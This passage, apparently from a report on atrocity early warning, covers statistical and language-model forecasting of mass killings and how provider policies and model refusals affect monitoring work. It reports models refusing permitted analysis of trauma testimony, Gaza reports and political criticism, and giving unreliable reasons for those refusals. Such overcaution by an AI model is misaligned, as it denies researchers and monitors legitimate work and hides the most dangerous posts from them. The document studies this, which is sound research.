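4. Staff give the model the latest full year of data, and it estimates each country's probability of a new mass killing within a two-year period.
5. They rank the countries and treat the top 30 as high-risk.

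The Early Warning Project's variables include population, infant mortality, recent coup attempts, battle deaths, earlier mass killings, discrimination against ethnic groups, political killings and bans on political parties. *Why We Assess Risks of Mass Killing Rather Than Genocide* explains that the project forecasts mass killing instead of genocide partly because a model needs enough past cases to learn from.

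The model is a logistic regression. It adds up the weighted variables and converts the total into a probability, so each risk factor multiplies the odds. In the 2024–25 edition, the average country's two-year risk was 1.6%, or odds of about 1 to 61. If a country's characteristics multiply those odds by five, its risk becomes 7.5%.

With so many variables and so few mass killings, a model can easily fit coincidences in the data. Goldsmith and Butcher (2017) warn that researchers can find, by trial and error, variables that fit past data very closely but then predict poorly. Statisticians call this overfitting. The Early Warning Project reduces it with a method that shrinks the weights of weak variables, often to zero.

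The weights also don't show what causes mass killing. Countries that haven't accepted a certain human rights protocol have a higher estimated risk, but persuading them to sign it would not necessarily prevent a massacre.

### The 2025–26 ranking

The Early Warning Project's *Countries at Risk for a New Intrastate Mass Killing*, a summary of the 2025–26 edition, ranks Myanmar first, followed by Chad, Sudan and India. The Wire's *India among top countries at risk of mass atrocities* reports an estimated 7.5% chance of a new mass killing in India by the end of 2026, the highest for any country without a mass killing already under way. No newer edition appears to have been published as of early December 2026, though the last two each came out in December.

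The forecast uses data from 2024 and covers 2025 and 2026, but the project published it in December 2025, when nearly half of that period had passed.

The ranking covers only new mass killings, in which a new perpetrator emerges or an existing one begins targeting a different group. Myanmar had three mass killings under way at the end of 2023, so its high rank reflects the chance of a fourth. An existing mass killing can get much worse without counting as a new one. For example, the project dates the mass killing by the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group, in Sudan's Darfur region to 2023, before the massacres in the Darfur city of El Fasher. Those massacres pushed violence against civilians in Africa to its highest level since 1994, according to Uppsala University data reported in *Conflicts around the globe hit highest levels since World War II* (Akinwotu, 2026).

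The project also excludes most killings by forces from another country, such as Russian attacks on civilians in Ukraine.

Small changes to the model can greatly change a country's rank. South Sudan rose from 86th to 18th between the 2023–24 and 2024–25 editions, although its data had barely changed. Burkina Faso rose from 29th to 6th, mainly because staff decided that a mass killing had begun there in 2019. A sudden jump is therefore worth checking against events in the country.

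The most widely cited ranking of atrocity risk has no variable for dangerous speech, so it does not directly account for the incitement that classifiers are meant to detect. The project that produces the ranking thinks dangerous speech might be a useful predictor but knows of no data that cover nearly all countries, go back far enough and arrive on time.

### How well the ranking has done

The project tested the model by training it on earlier years and checking its forecasts against later ones. In any given year, about two out of three countries that had a new mass killing were in the model's top 30.

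The 30 highest-ranked countries account for two-thirds of new mass killings, while a random list of 30 out of 168 countries would account for only 18%, so the ranking does much better than chance. Assuming two new mass killings a year, a top-30 country has about a 4% chance of one in a given year, and any other country about 0.5%. Still, the list misses a third of new mass killings, and in a typical year at least 28 of the 30 countries on it have none.

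In The Monkey Cage's *A new project wants to forecast mass killings before they happen* (2015), the project's founders said Egypt, Nigeria and South Sudan had all ranked among the highest-risk countries before state forces began mass killings there. They added that such events were too rare to judge the system's accuracy with much confidence.

### How to judge a forecast of 7.5%

Whether or not a mass killing begins in India in 2026, the outcome won't prove the 7.5% estimate wrong. One outcome is very little evidence of whether a probability was accurate, so evaluators score many forecasts together.

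A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A lower score is better. The table compares three forecasts for one country.

| Forecast | Score if no mass killing begins | Score if one begins |
|---|---|---|
| 7.5% | 0.0056 | 0.856 |
| 1.6%, the average country's risk | 0.0003 | 0.968 |
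| 0% | 0 | 1 |

The 7.5% forecast scores slightly worse than the others if no mass killing begins, but much better if one does. Suppose a forecaster gives 7.5% to each of 40 countries and three of them have a mass killing, exactly as expected. The average score is 0.069. Giving all 40 countries 1.6% would score 0.073. Ruling out mass killing everywhere would be useless as a forecast, but it would score 0.075, only 0.006 worse than the excellent 7.5% forecasts.

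Evaluators can also check calibration, meaning whether events given a 7.5% chance happen about 7.5% of the time. In the 2024–25 edition, about eight countries had risks between 5% and 10%. If the true risk is 7.5%, there is a 5% chance that 39 such forecasts in a row will end without a mass killing. At eight forecasts every two years, it would take about ten years to collect 39, and that many could only reveal estimates that were far too high. Telling a true risk of 7.5% from one of 4% would take roughly 300 forecasts, or about 75 years. Countries in the same region also affect each other, which weakens the evidence further.

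The model's calibration is slightly in doubt because its average two-year estimate is 1.6%, while the project puts the historical rate at 1.4% of countries a year, or nearly 3% over two years. The individual percentages may be too low even if the countries are ranked well. The ranking matters more to most users, because they use the list to choose which countries to study closely.

### Forecasting deaths month by month

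Forecasters who predict more frequent events can learn from their mistakes sooner. VIEWS makes monthly forecasts of conflict deaths up to three years ahead. Its model combines past violence with data on economies, climate, geography and political institutions. For 2026, PRIO (2025) published central estimates of 28,300 battle deaths in Ukraine, 7,700 in Israel and Palestine, 4,300 in Sudan and 2,000 in Pakistan.

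VIEWS correctly identified seven of the ten deadliest countries in 2024 and six of the ten in 2023. Judging that record would require comparing it with a forecast that repeats the previous year's list, because long wars tend to stay deadly. *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* (Mittermaier, Bohne and colleagues, 2026) reports that single-number conflict forecasts often struggle to beat simple rules like this, and that current systems are much better at finding places at risk than at predicting when violence will erupt. This is because data on past violence are often the only detailed and up-to-date information available, and they mostly identify places where people are already fighting.

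VIEWS also makes forecasts for grid cells about 55 kilometres across. In an average month, fewer than 0.4% of these cells in Africa and the Middle East have any recorded deaths from fighting that involves a government. With so few cases to learn from, most models spread the risk over too wide an area. *The geometry of conflict* (Schincariol, 2026) gives an example from the border of Kenya and Somalia, where VIEWS predicted more than seven deaths in each of 19 cells during the first half of 2023. Only seven cells had that many. Schincariol's model, which looks for similar patterns in past conflicts, predicted eight such cells.

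Mittermaier and colleagues try to show the uncertainty in their forecasts by estimating a probability for each possible number of deaths instead of a single figure. This suits atrocity warning, where a small chance of thousands of deaths matters more than the most likely outcome. In tests on data from 2018 to 2023, their models consistently beat benchmarks built from conflict history, though the differences in score were tiny because nearly all the cells had no deaths.

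The headline figures from VIEWS cover only fighting in which a government takes part, so they are a poor guide to massacres of unarmed people, as a count of ACLED's battles would be. A country could have few battle deaths and still be close to a mass killing.

### Forecasting from news topics

Conflictforecast.org makes monthly forecasts for countries and districts based on the topics of news stories. Its method comes from work by the economists Hannes Mueller and Christopher Rauh, who used software to sort millions of newspaper articles into topics and measured how much space each topic took up. A shift in coverage can raise or lower a country's estimated risk before anyone has been killed, and the site shows which topics changed the estimate.

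*Do Large Language Models Know Conflict?* (Nemkova, Lingareddy and colleagues, 2025) reports that these topics helped to predict outbreaks even in countries with no earlier conflict, where systems that depend on past violence have the least information to work with. But the method uses only the topics, so it loses most of what the articles say. A language model can read the articles themselves, which is the best reason to expect it to improve the forecasts.

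### GPT-4 and Llama 2 in five countries

Nemkova and colleagues tested this idea with GPT-4 and the open-weight Llama 2. For each month from 2020 to 2024, the models predicted whether a country would see escalation, de-escalation, stable conflict or peace, and how many people would die. They made each prediction twice, first using only what they had learned in training (parametric knowledge), and then with a summary of the past three months' news, two measures of how hostile the coverage was, and weekly death counts. The table shows GPT-4's results without and with this material.

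| Country | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | Average error in deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethiopia | 0.27 → 0.27 | 0.21 → 0.21 | 447 → 447 |
| Sudan | 0.75 → 0.73 | 0.21 → 0.33 | 513 → 518 |
| Somalia | 0.17 → 0.14 | 0.12 → 0.10 | 326 → 363 |
| Israel | 0.41 → 0.38 | 0.15 → 0.27 | 218 → 94 |
| Iran | 0.47 → 0.34 | 0.16 → 0.20 | 176 → 97 |

The paper's text reports an improvement for Ethiopia, but the published scores for that country with and without the news are identical to the last decimal. GPT-4 probably didn't give exactly the same answers both times, so the same results may have been entered twice.

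Accuracy fell in the other four countries, slightly in some and substantially in others, but macro-F1 rose in three of them. Sudan shows how accuracy can fall while macro-F1 rises. Without the news, GPT-4's scores there exactly match those of a program that gives the same label every month. That label was right three-quarters of the time, so accuracy was high, but macro-F1 was low because the model never correctly identified the other three situations. With the news, it used other labels and got some of them right.

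The death estimates improved a lot for Israel and Iran. The prompt included death counts for the previous 12 weeks, so GPT-4 may have stayed close to those numbers.

Llama 2's results are harder to use. Its scores for Israel without news are identical to GPT-4's scores with news. For Ethiopia with news, the table lists an accuracy of zero and an F1 well above zero, which is impossible. Among the three remaining countries, Llama 2's scores clearly improved with news only for Somalia, where macro-F1 rose from 0.03 to 0.15.

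### Constant alarm in neglected wars

GPT-4's unchanging label for Sudan was an early sign of a wider problem. *Invisible Conflicts*, a paper presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, tested Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o in 22 countries. It first measured the number of English-language news articles per event that ACLED recorded between 2020 and early 2026. Israel had 224 times as many articles per event as Myanmar. The models then had to predict, given only a country's name and a date, whether deaths would rise more than 30% above their recent level.

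Recall was 0.918 in the countries with the least coverage and 0.231 in those with the most. The higher figure came from models predicting escalation nearly all the time. Nemkova (2026), in *The Limits of LLM Forecasting*, reports the same work in more detail, with scores for the most recent 30 months in each country. Llama predicted escalation in Myanmar in all 30 months, so its forecasts couldn't be used to tell dangerous months from ordinary ones. Deaths escalated in three of those months, which gave Llama perfect recall even though nine out of ten of its forecasts were wrong.

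The table compares forecasters in the seven least-covered countries, which had 53 escalations in 210 months. The counts follow from the published precision and recall.

| Forecaster | Alarms | Escalations caught | False alarms | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always predict escalation | 210 | 53 | 157 | 0.40 |
| Llama 3.3, name and date only | 210 | 53 | 157 | 0.40 |
| Llama 3.3 with event counts | 70 | 21 | 49 | 0.34 |
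| GPT-4o, name and date only | 145 | 32 | 113 | 0.32 |
| GPT-4o with event counts | 43 | 8 | 35 | 0.17 |
| Logistic regression | 117 | 34 | 83 | 0.40 |

The regression used 11 measurements of recent violence, and its inputs didn't identify the country. Its F1 equals that of raising an alarm every month, but it caught almost two-thirds of the escalations with a little over half as many alarms. F1 doesn't reflect this difference because an alarm every month catches every escalation, which raises F1 a lot when a quarter of all months have one. Across all 22 countries, the regression had an F1 of 0.40, Llama 0.37 and GPT-4o 0.33.

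GPT-4o made the opposite mistake in the four most-covered countries. It never predicted escalation there, so it missed all five escalations, one in Israel and four in Iran. It also missed all 11 in Ethiopia, a country with several recent mass killings.

#### Is news coverage the cause?

Nemkova attributes the pattern to unequal coverage in the models' training data, but a simpler explanation is that the countries counted as neglected tend to be more violent. The measure divides articles by violent events, so a country with many events can count as neglected even if it is widely covered. Ukraine had 1.1 million articles, the most of any country, and still fell in the middle group. Violence escalated in 25% of months in the least-covered countries, compared with 4% in the most-covered group, which includes Poland and Belarus. A forecaster who knew only the countries' names would therefore be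 right to consider escalation more likely in the Democratic Republic of Congo than in Poland.

The models' behaviour outside the least-covered group supports this explanation. Both predicted every escalation in Haiti, Mali and Sudan, which are in the middle group, but their precision was low, as it would be if they predicted escalation all the time. They seem to have sorted countries into war zones and other places. Coverage may still influence which countries a model treats as war zones, but the study cannot separate this effect from that of the level of violence.

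The comparison with the regression was also uneven. The language models received only a name and a date, while the regression received recent death counts. This contradicts Nemkova's statement that the language models had all of the regression's information and more. A model with no information about a particular month has little basis for changing its answer from one month to the next.

### Why the studies disagree about extra evidence

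Adding event counts to the prompt lowered Llama's overall F1 from 0.37 to 0.25 and GPT-4o's from 0.33 to 0.17. Nemkova concludes that extra evidence can't fix the problem. The 2025 study concluded nearly the opposite, that retrieved material improved performance. The studies differ partly in what their prompts contained. The 2025 prompt had news summaries and recent weekly deaths, while the 2026 prompt had three monthly event totals that stopped before the most recent period. Those totals didn't include deaths, which the models had to predict.

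Differences in scoring also contributed to the gap between the two studies' results. In both studies, the evidence made models stop repeating one answer. That raises macro-F1 over four labels, as it did for GPT-4 in Sudan, but it can lower F1 for escalation alone, because a model that stops always predicting escalation loses its perfect recall. With event counts, Llama's precision in the least-covered countries rose from 0.25 to 0.30, slightly above the regression's, even though its F1 fell.

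The effect varied greatly by country. In Myanmar, GPT-4o raised five alarms with event counts, down from 30 without them, and caught all three escalations. In the Democratic Republic of Congo, both models went from catching most or all of the escalations to catching none. Results from so few cases could easily be chance, and they don't support a general rule that evidence helps or harms.

### Making a model check its own forecast

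*What Drives LLM Self-Reflection?* (Nemkova and Indukuri, 2026) later tested a model with much more evidence. Llama 3.3 70B received economic indicators, news topics, the outputs of two conventional forecasting models and statistics on 60 days of conflict. It had to predict whether deaths in Sudan, Ethiopia, Somalia, Myanmar or Ukraine over the next two weeks would exceed 130% of their recent level.

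In the best version, Llama made a forecast and then identified what might be wrong with it, such as conflicting sources or unusual local conditions. Each possible problem triggered a specific instruction, such as to compare the sources one by one. In a simpler version, Llama could only keep its forecast or compare the evidence again. The 310 cases included 65 escalations.

| Version | Alarms | Escalations caught | Precision | F1 |
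|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checking | 115 | 25 | 0.22 | 0.28 |
| General checking | 158 | 33 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| Diagnosis with a matching instruction | 167 | 44 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| Always predict escalation | 310 | 65 | 0.21 | 0.35 |

Without a checking step, Llama's alarms were hardly more accurate than random alarms, despite the evidence in the prompt. The best version caught many more escalations, but its advantages over always raising an alarm and over a version that picked the diagnosis at random are both small enough to be due to chance.

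Llama's probabilities were even less informative. After statistical correction, every version had a Brier score of about 0.166, the same as a forecaster would get by answering "21%" every time. A monitoring group could not have used these probabilities to decide which alarms to take seriously.

In Myanmar, Llama's F1 was zero without checking and 0.35 with the best version. In Nemkova's test, which used a longer forecast window, the same model predicted escalation in Myanmar every month when given no evidence. The model can therefore predict escalation every month or miss every escalation, depending on the prompt and the task.

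### When a model already knows the outcome

Leakage occurs when information about the outcome reaches a model before it makes its forecast. A 2026 model asked whether a mass killing would begin in Sudan in 2023 can answer from training data about the war there, so a high score on such questions measures memory.

Leakage probably affected the 2025 study, because GPT-4's training data included news from many of the months it was asked to predict. That makes GPT-4's poor results more striking. Nemkova's 30 test months begin around September 2023, near the training cutoffs of both models she tested.

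*When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) cites research showing that models told to pretend they don't know an outcome do not reliably behave as if they didn't know it. Leakage can also come from the evidence, since a search tool may return an article written after the forecast date and ACLED's records may include later corrections. Researchers can also give the outcome away by asking only about countries where something happened.

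A monitoring group can prevent most leakage by following a few rules:

- Ask only about periods after the model's training data ends.
- Save articles and event data on the day they appear, and give the model only those copies.
- Put the same question to every country on a fixed list.
- Record each forecast, with its date, before anyone knows the outcome.

Entrants in a recent VIEWS competition predicted deaths for July 2024 to June 2025 before those months had happened. The project tracks the results publicly.

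### Frontier models and the 2026 Iran war

Li and colleagues avoided most leakage by choosing a war that began after their models' training data ended. They picked 11 moments between 27 February and 6 March 2026, during the outbreak of the US-Israeli war with Iran. At each moment, models including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash received news published up to then and estimated probabilities for several questions, 42 in all. The number of available articles grew from 158 to 1,787, but only the most recent fit in the prompt.

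On 27 February, the day before the first strikes, the models all described war as close but differed on the peace talks in Geneva. GPT-5.4 and Gemini gave considerable weight to reports of progress, and their assessments were that the United States might still prefer sanctions or diplomacy. Claude's assessment was that the military build-up had gone too far for that. Claude was right, but one correct forecast doesn't show that it is the better forecaster.

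The researchers found the models more reliable on economics and logistics than on politics with many competing actors. This is discouraging for atrocity warning, which often depends on what a government, several militias and their local allies will each decide to do. The study covered the war's outbreak and spread, economic shocks and political signals, so it provides little direct evidence about mass killing.

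Some later information may still have reached the models. In an answer for 28 February, Claude discussed the appointment of Mojtaba Khamenei as Iran's supreme leader, which the study's timeline dates to 3 March. The researchers selected articles by publication time but downloaded the full text from news sites, so a publisher may have updated an article before they downloaded it. Or early reports may have named him before the official announcement. The researchers also chose their questions after the war had started, partly by asking people in the region which moments they remembered best.

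Li and colleagues mention ForecastBench, a test that uses questions about the future. In 2024, language models did substantially worse on it than expert human forecasters. That result is too old to show how they compare now. There appears to be no published test of how well a 2026 model predicts where new mass killings will begin.

### Combining a language model with a statistical forecast

A test on mass killings alone would take decades, for the same reasons that the 7.5% estimate is hard to judge. Researchers therefore have to use more common events, such as rising deaths, which can be poor substitutes. Under the 130% rule, an increase from 10 deaths to 14 is an escalation, but an increase from 1,000 to 1,290 is not. A better substitute would be the number of civilians killed in deliberate attacks, with forecasts scored for every country each month. Any such test should compare the model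 with a forecast that always raises the alarm, one that repeats last month's figure, and a simple regression.

For now, the safest use of a language model is to update a statistical model's input data. The Early Warning Project's online tool lets users change a country's risk factors and see the new estimate. In the 2024–25 edition, Bangladesh had a risk of 4.9%, based on data from 2023. If a user enters that political killings have become systematic and are approved by top leaders, the estimate rises to 8% and the country's rank moves from 13th to 6th.

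A language model could search the current year's news for coups, party bans and political killings, and propose changes to the regression's inputs with the supporting passages. A person would approve each change, and the regression would calculate the probability. This uses language models for reading, which they do well, and not for turning figures into a forecast, the step at which Llama and GPT-4o did worst in these tests.

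A language model might also help create the missing data on dangerous speech by coding old newspapers and broadcasts from many countries. But its training data would show which of those countries later had a genocide, so it might rate the same words as more dangerous in Rwanda than in Tanzania. The Early Warning Project tries to avoid variables with this kind of hindsight. Researchers could remove names and dates from the texts first, though a model may still recognise a well-known speech. Coding new speech as it appears, before anyone knows what will follow, would avoid this problem, but building a record long enough to train on would take many years.

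## How safety policies and refusals affect the work

Monitoring groups use language models to analyze calls to murder, accounts of torture and the names of suspected killers. AI companies try to prevent their models from writing such material or helping anyone act on it, and these precautions can also obstruct people trying to prevent violence. The written rules of Anthropic and OpenAI mostly allow atrocity monitoring, although their limits on tracking individuals could apply to part of it. Refusals in practice are harder to predict, and a group that doesn't count them can miss the most violent posts without noticing.

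### Four separate barriers

A usage policy is a provider's rules for what customers may do with its models. A refusal is when a model declines to do all or part of a task, and developers train models to refuse certain requests. A guardrail is a separate filter that checks a model's inputs or outputs. A provider can also restrict or close a customer's account.

| Barrier | Who controls it | What the user notices | What the user can do |
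|---|---|---|---|
| Usage policy | The provider | Often nothing | Ask for a written exception |
| Trained refusal | The model's developer | A reply that declines the task or avoids part of it | Explain the task better or try another model |
| Guardrail | Whoever runs the service | An error or a notice of blocked content | Turn the filter off, if the host allows it |
| Account enforcement | The provider | A warning, slower service or a closed account | Appeal |

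Customers control some guardrails. *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), a study by the Oversight Board, the independent body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions, used models hosted by Google and Microsoft with both companies' extra content filters switched off.

A model can refuse a request that complies with the usage policy, or a guardrail can block it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tells customers that a block by its automatic safeguards is not in itself a sign that they broke the rules. Models also don't always behave as their developers intend. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow its published description of how they should behave, and *SpecEval* (2025) tests how closely models follow such descriptions.

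### What the usage policies forbid

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids customers to incite, facilitate or promote violent extremism or hateful behaviour, or to promote violence or intimidation against anyone, but it doesn't forbid them to read, translate, classify or count other people's incitement. OpenAI's shorter *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, ban the use of its services for threats, intimidation and "terrorism or violence, including hate-based violence". This ban also covers committing or supporting violence but not studying it.

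The rules on surveillance come closer to covering what monitors do. Anthropic forbids customers to track a person without consent by monitoring their online activities, communications or associations, even if the customers only analyse data already collected. OpenAI forbids monitoring or profiling people's private or sensitive information without their authorisation. It also forbids classifying individuals by their social behaviour or personal traits, which includes inferring sensitive attributes. Ethnicity and religion presumably count as sensitive.

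The Rabat test requires some of this information. The militia commander's post about the Orrin market was more alarming than the club secretary's identical one because the commander led armed men and his earlier "clean-ups" had driven families out of two villages. To know this, a group has to follow a named man's posts over time without his permission. It may also have to guess from a name whether a speaker belongs to the group under attack. Applying the speaker and intent factors more carefully brings a group closer to the profiling that both companies restrict.

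Anthropic exempts several activities from its surveillance rules, including content moderation, journalism, aggregated or anonymised analysis, and legal research by courts and law enforcement agencies, provided nobody uses them for a banned purpose. A weekly count of hateful posts by district is clearly allowed because it is aggregated analysis. The exemptions do not list human rights monitoring as such.

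Some rules depend on the purpose of the work. Anthropic bans unmasking anonymous accounts when the aim is to harass, intimidate, surveil or harm the people behind them. Investigators trying to show that an army secretly ran a network of celebrity pages, as Myanmar's army did, would probably not break this rule. The ban on tracking a person's online activity applies whatever the purpose.

### What is unclear for a human rights group

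Neither policy clearly answers several questions that a group would need to settle before it starts:

- Does its work count as journalism or content moderation? A group that publishes its findings resembles a news organisation, and one that reports posts to a platform resembles a moderator. A group that privately warns villages resembles neither.
- May it follow a general's public posts? OpenAI's monitoring rule covers "private or sensitive information", which public speeches are probably not. But its rule against classifying individuals by their behaviour has no exception for public figures, and neither does Anthropic's tracking rule.
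- May it send results to the authorities? Anthropic forbids identifying content for a government to censor, and suggesting whom to investigate or prosecute. OpenAI requires prior approval for law enforcement and intelligence purposes. It is unclear whether a file for a war crimes prosecutor falls under these rules.
- What if the work is illegal where the group operates? Anthropic requires customers to obey local law, and the Oversight Board notes that DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI do too. If a military government makes it a crime to document the army's abuses, a local monitor who does so breaks the provider's rules on paper.
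- May it train its own classifier on a model's labels? Anthropic forbids using outputs to train any AI model without authorisation. OpenAI forbids it for models intended to replace its own models or services, and explicitly includes labels. If a group trained a small classifier on labels from GPT-6 Sol so that it could stop paying for GPT-6 Sol, OpenAI might call the classifier a substitute. Labels from human reviewers avoid the problem.

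These uncertainties matter because a provider can act on suspicion. Anthropic may slow, suspend or end a customer's access if it suspects a violation. OpenAI allows appeals, but an appeal that succeeded a week later would be of little use to a group that lost its account during a massacre.

### What OpenAI's models may do with text a user supplies

OpenAI also publishes the Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) included a rule that suits atrocity monitoring well. Under this rule, models should comply with limited requests to transform or analyse text that the user has pasted in, even if the result would otherwise be disallowed. The rule covers translating, summarising and classifying, and OpenAI named content moderation and annotation as legitimate reasons for it. OpenAI argues that a user who already has a text gains little ability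 to do harm from a translation or a label.

The rule has limits, which the table applies to tasks that a monitoring group might want done.

| Task | Allowed under the October 2025 text? |
|---|---|
| Label a pasted post that calls for killing | Yes |
| Translate a pasted transcript of a hate broadcast | Yes |
| Extract names from a pasted witness statement | Probably, since one of OpenAI's examples extracts phone numbers from a directory |
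| Quote a short piece of propaganda to explain why it is harmful | Yes, if clearly marked as a quotation |
| Retrieve a banned pamphlet from its title or web address | No |
| Fill in missing words in a damaged recording of a call to kill | No |
| Write new hateful sentences to test a classifier | Probably not |
| Write counter-messages designed to shift the political views of one ethnic group | No |

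The last two rows affect useful work. OpenAI stated that a good cause doesn't justify producing new disallowed material, even for apparently legitimate research. The Model Spec does allow hateful language in analytical or educational contexts, so the position on test cases isn't completely clear. Native speakers can write the cases and a model can translate them, much as *SEAHateCheck* used models to translate its templates.

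OpenAI published a newer version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the new text organises the guidance around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimisation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, judged it similar to the previous version in philosophy and practice. Groups that rely on the exact wording of the rule should still check the new version.

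### Refusals in interviews with survivors of gun violence

Zhu, Stringfield and colleagues (2026) found a high refusal rate in research on firearm violence in the United States. In *Can LLMs Understand the Impact of Trauma?*, they asked two small open-weight models from 2024, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to list the themes in interviews with 21 Black men from the Washington area who had survived such violence. They divided most of the transcripts into short passages and ran 118 experiments with different prompts and ways of splitting the text.

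The models refused 44% of requests on average, but the rate varied widely between experiments, with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. The most common reason given for refusing was that the men's descriptions of violence were too graphic. A racial slur that some men used in ordinary speech, without meaning it as an insult, almost guaranteed a refusal. The models also often refused passages about race and sexual activity, two of the study's topics. For some men, the refusals removed up to 65% of what they had said.

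Many of the prompts told the model to act as an anthropologist trying to understand survivors' experiences. Stating a research purpose therefore doesn't always prevent refusals, at least in models like these.

Experiments with more refusals did not score noticeably worse, and each model's best run found all 11 of the main themes that human researchers had identified. Themes recur, so a model that skips half of an interview may find the same ones in the other half. Incitement detection can't rely on this repetition. If a model refuses to process a post telling people where to gather on Thursday, that information may not appear anywhere else.

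This study is relevant to atrocity work by analogy, because massacre survivors also describe wounds and sexual violence and repeat their attackers' slurs. A model that refuses one kind of testimony may well refuse the other. But the 44% refusal rate comes from two small models in one family, and current frontier models may refuse far less often.

### Refusals to criticise governments

In March 2026, the Oversight Board asked ten commercial models for a protest flyer and a satirical limerick about leaders and institutions in ten jurisdictions. Five of these actively punish criticism of the authorities: Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey. The other five, Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States, are more permissive. The models refused 34% of requests about the restrictive jurisdictions and 14% of those about the permissive ones, even though the researchers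 sent every request from Australia.

The averages hide large differences between models. The table shows the eight for which the Board's text gives both rates.

| Model | Refused, permissive jurisdictions | Refused, restrictive jurisdictions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
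| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

The Board cannot tell what caused the gap. It raises the possibility that models have absorbed the speech laws of repressive states, and some refusals cited such laws. But Taiwan, which protects free speech, had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten jurisdictions, which casts doubt on this explanation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5% of requests about Taiwan and only 7.5% of those about the other permissive jurisdictions. Some models may be reacting to whatever seems politically sensitive, whether or not a law forbids it.

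These results also apply only by analogy, since the models had to write criticism rather than analyse it. They provide little evidence of whether a model will label a post. The closest task in atrocity work is drafting a public statement that accuses a government of killing civilians, and models may help less with this when the government is among those that most restrict speech.

### Blocked summaries about the war in Gaza

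One user's experience is closer to the daily work of atrocity researchers. In *Silenced by Design*, El Touny (2026) asked Microsoft's Copilot to summarise two publications on the use of AI in the war in Gaza: a +972 Magazine article about Lavender, an Israeli targeting system, and a report from SETA, a think tank. Copilot refused both requests, and refused again when El Touny repeated them before submitting the paper. ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok provided summaries without adding any warning.

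Copilot's reply gave "blocked content" as the reason for the refusal. El Touny concludes that the developer blocked the material because it was politically sensitive, and calls the refusal closer to censorship than protection. That may be right, but a trained refusal, a filter for violent content or a restriction on particular websites could each produce the same reply.

The Oversight Board's results show why a model's explanation for a refusal is weak evidence of the cause. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to write a flyer against Turkey's president on the grounds that it could not target any political figure, "regardless of country". It then wrote flyers against Donald Trump and King Charles III every time the researchers asked. A model generates a plausible reason the same way it generates any other text. A monitoring group should therefore test what triggers refusals by changing one feature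 of a post at a time, rather than rely on the model's explanations.

### Which results carry over

El Touny's case involves the right kind of material but only two documents. The tests of hate speech classifiers described earlier are more reassuring. If the researchers counted refusals as errors, GPT-6 Sol can't have refused many of the hateful test cases in HateCheck, because its score was nearly perfect. But those test cases are short sentences, and a page of testimony about a massacre is much more graphic.

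Refusal rates also change when companies update their models, as the Board points out, so its figures from March 2026 may no longer hold. The Board tested only in English, so its results can't show whether the same models refuse more often in Burmese or Tigrinya. Zhu and colleagues found that expressions from African American English made refusals more likely, which is some evidence that language matters. A Rwandan survivor may use *inyenzi* to report what the militias called her, but a model could treat the word as it treated the slur in the interviews.

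A direct test would give current models real incitement, testimony and massacre reports in several languages, and count how often they refuse at each level of graphic detail. A group can do this on a small scale by recording refusals when it runs its minimum test for a new language.

### How refusals lower recall

The average refusal rate is a poor measure of the damage, because refusals may be concentrated in the posts that matter most. In the first worked example, the classifier caught 80 of 100 inciting posts among 10,000. Suppose 40 of the 100 were open calls to kill and 60 were coded or implied, and that the classifier caught 38 of the open calls, which are easier to detect, and 42 of the rest.

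Now suppose the model refuses 100 of the 10,000 posts because they are too violent. Twenty are open calls to kill, and 80 are harmless texts such as news reports and testimony. The program that collects the answers counts anything other than "yes" as "no".

| Type of inciting post | Number | Caught with no refusals | Refused | Caught if a refusal counts as "no" | Caught if people read refused posts |
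|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open calls to kill | 40 | 38 | 20 | 19 | 39 |
| Coded or implied | 60 | 42 | 0 | 42 | 42 |
| Total | 100 | 80 | 20 | 61 | 81 |

The model refused only 1% of the posts, but recall fell from 0.80 to 0.61, and recall on open calls to kill fell from 0.95 to below 0.50. If the group left refused posts out of its test, it would calculate recall as 61 out of 80, or 0.76, and might conclude that little was wrong.

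The last column shows that the loss is easy to repair once the group knows about it. In this example, a refusal is a fairly good warning sign, because one in five refused posts is incitement, compared with one in 100 of all posts. The group can read the refused posts in little time and find 20 of the most dangerous messages in the collection.

Refusals can also distort trends. Suppose a model sees 40 open calls to kill in one week, refuses 10 and flags 30. The next week it sees 60, but they are more graphic, so it refuses 36 and flags 24. Incitement has risen by half, but the group's chart of flagged calls shows a fall of a fifth.

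The same thing can happen to event records. In the earlier example of an army that killed 2,000 men in 50 villages, a model might refuse to process the reports from 30 villages because they described the bodies. The records would then show only 800 deaths, which is below the threshold for a mass killing. A forecaster who used those records would assume that no one had been killed in the other 30 villages.

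### The case for the limits

Companies have good reasons to restrict what their models do with this material, because the same abilities can help people who plan or incite violence.

Someone who wants to incite violence can ask a model for a hundred versions of a rumour, each adapted to a different district. The Oversight Board's test suggests that trained refusals stop most direct requests of a related kind. Its researchers asked models to justify violence against a leader or institution, or to write a satirical limerick endorsing it. The models refused 94% of the time for permissive jurisdictions and 92% for restrictive ones. Several requests in every hundred succeeded although the researchers did not try to trick the models, and determined people would try. The targets were governments and politicians, so the rates for incitement against an ethnic minority could be different.

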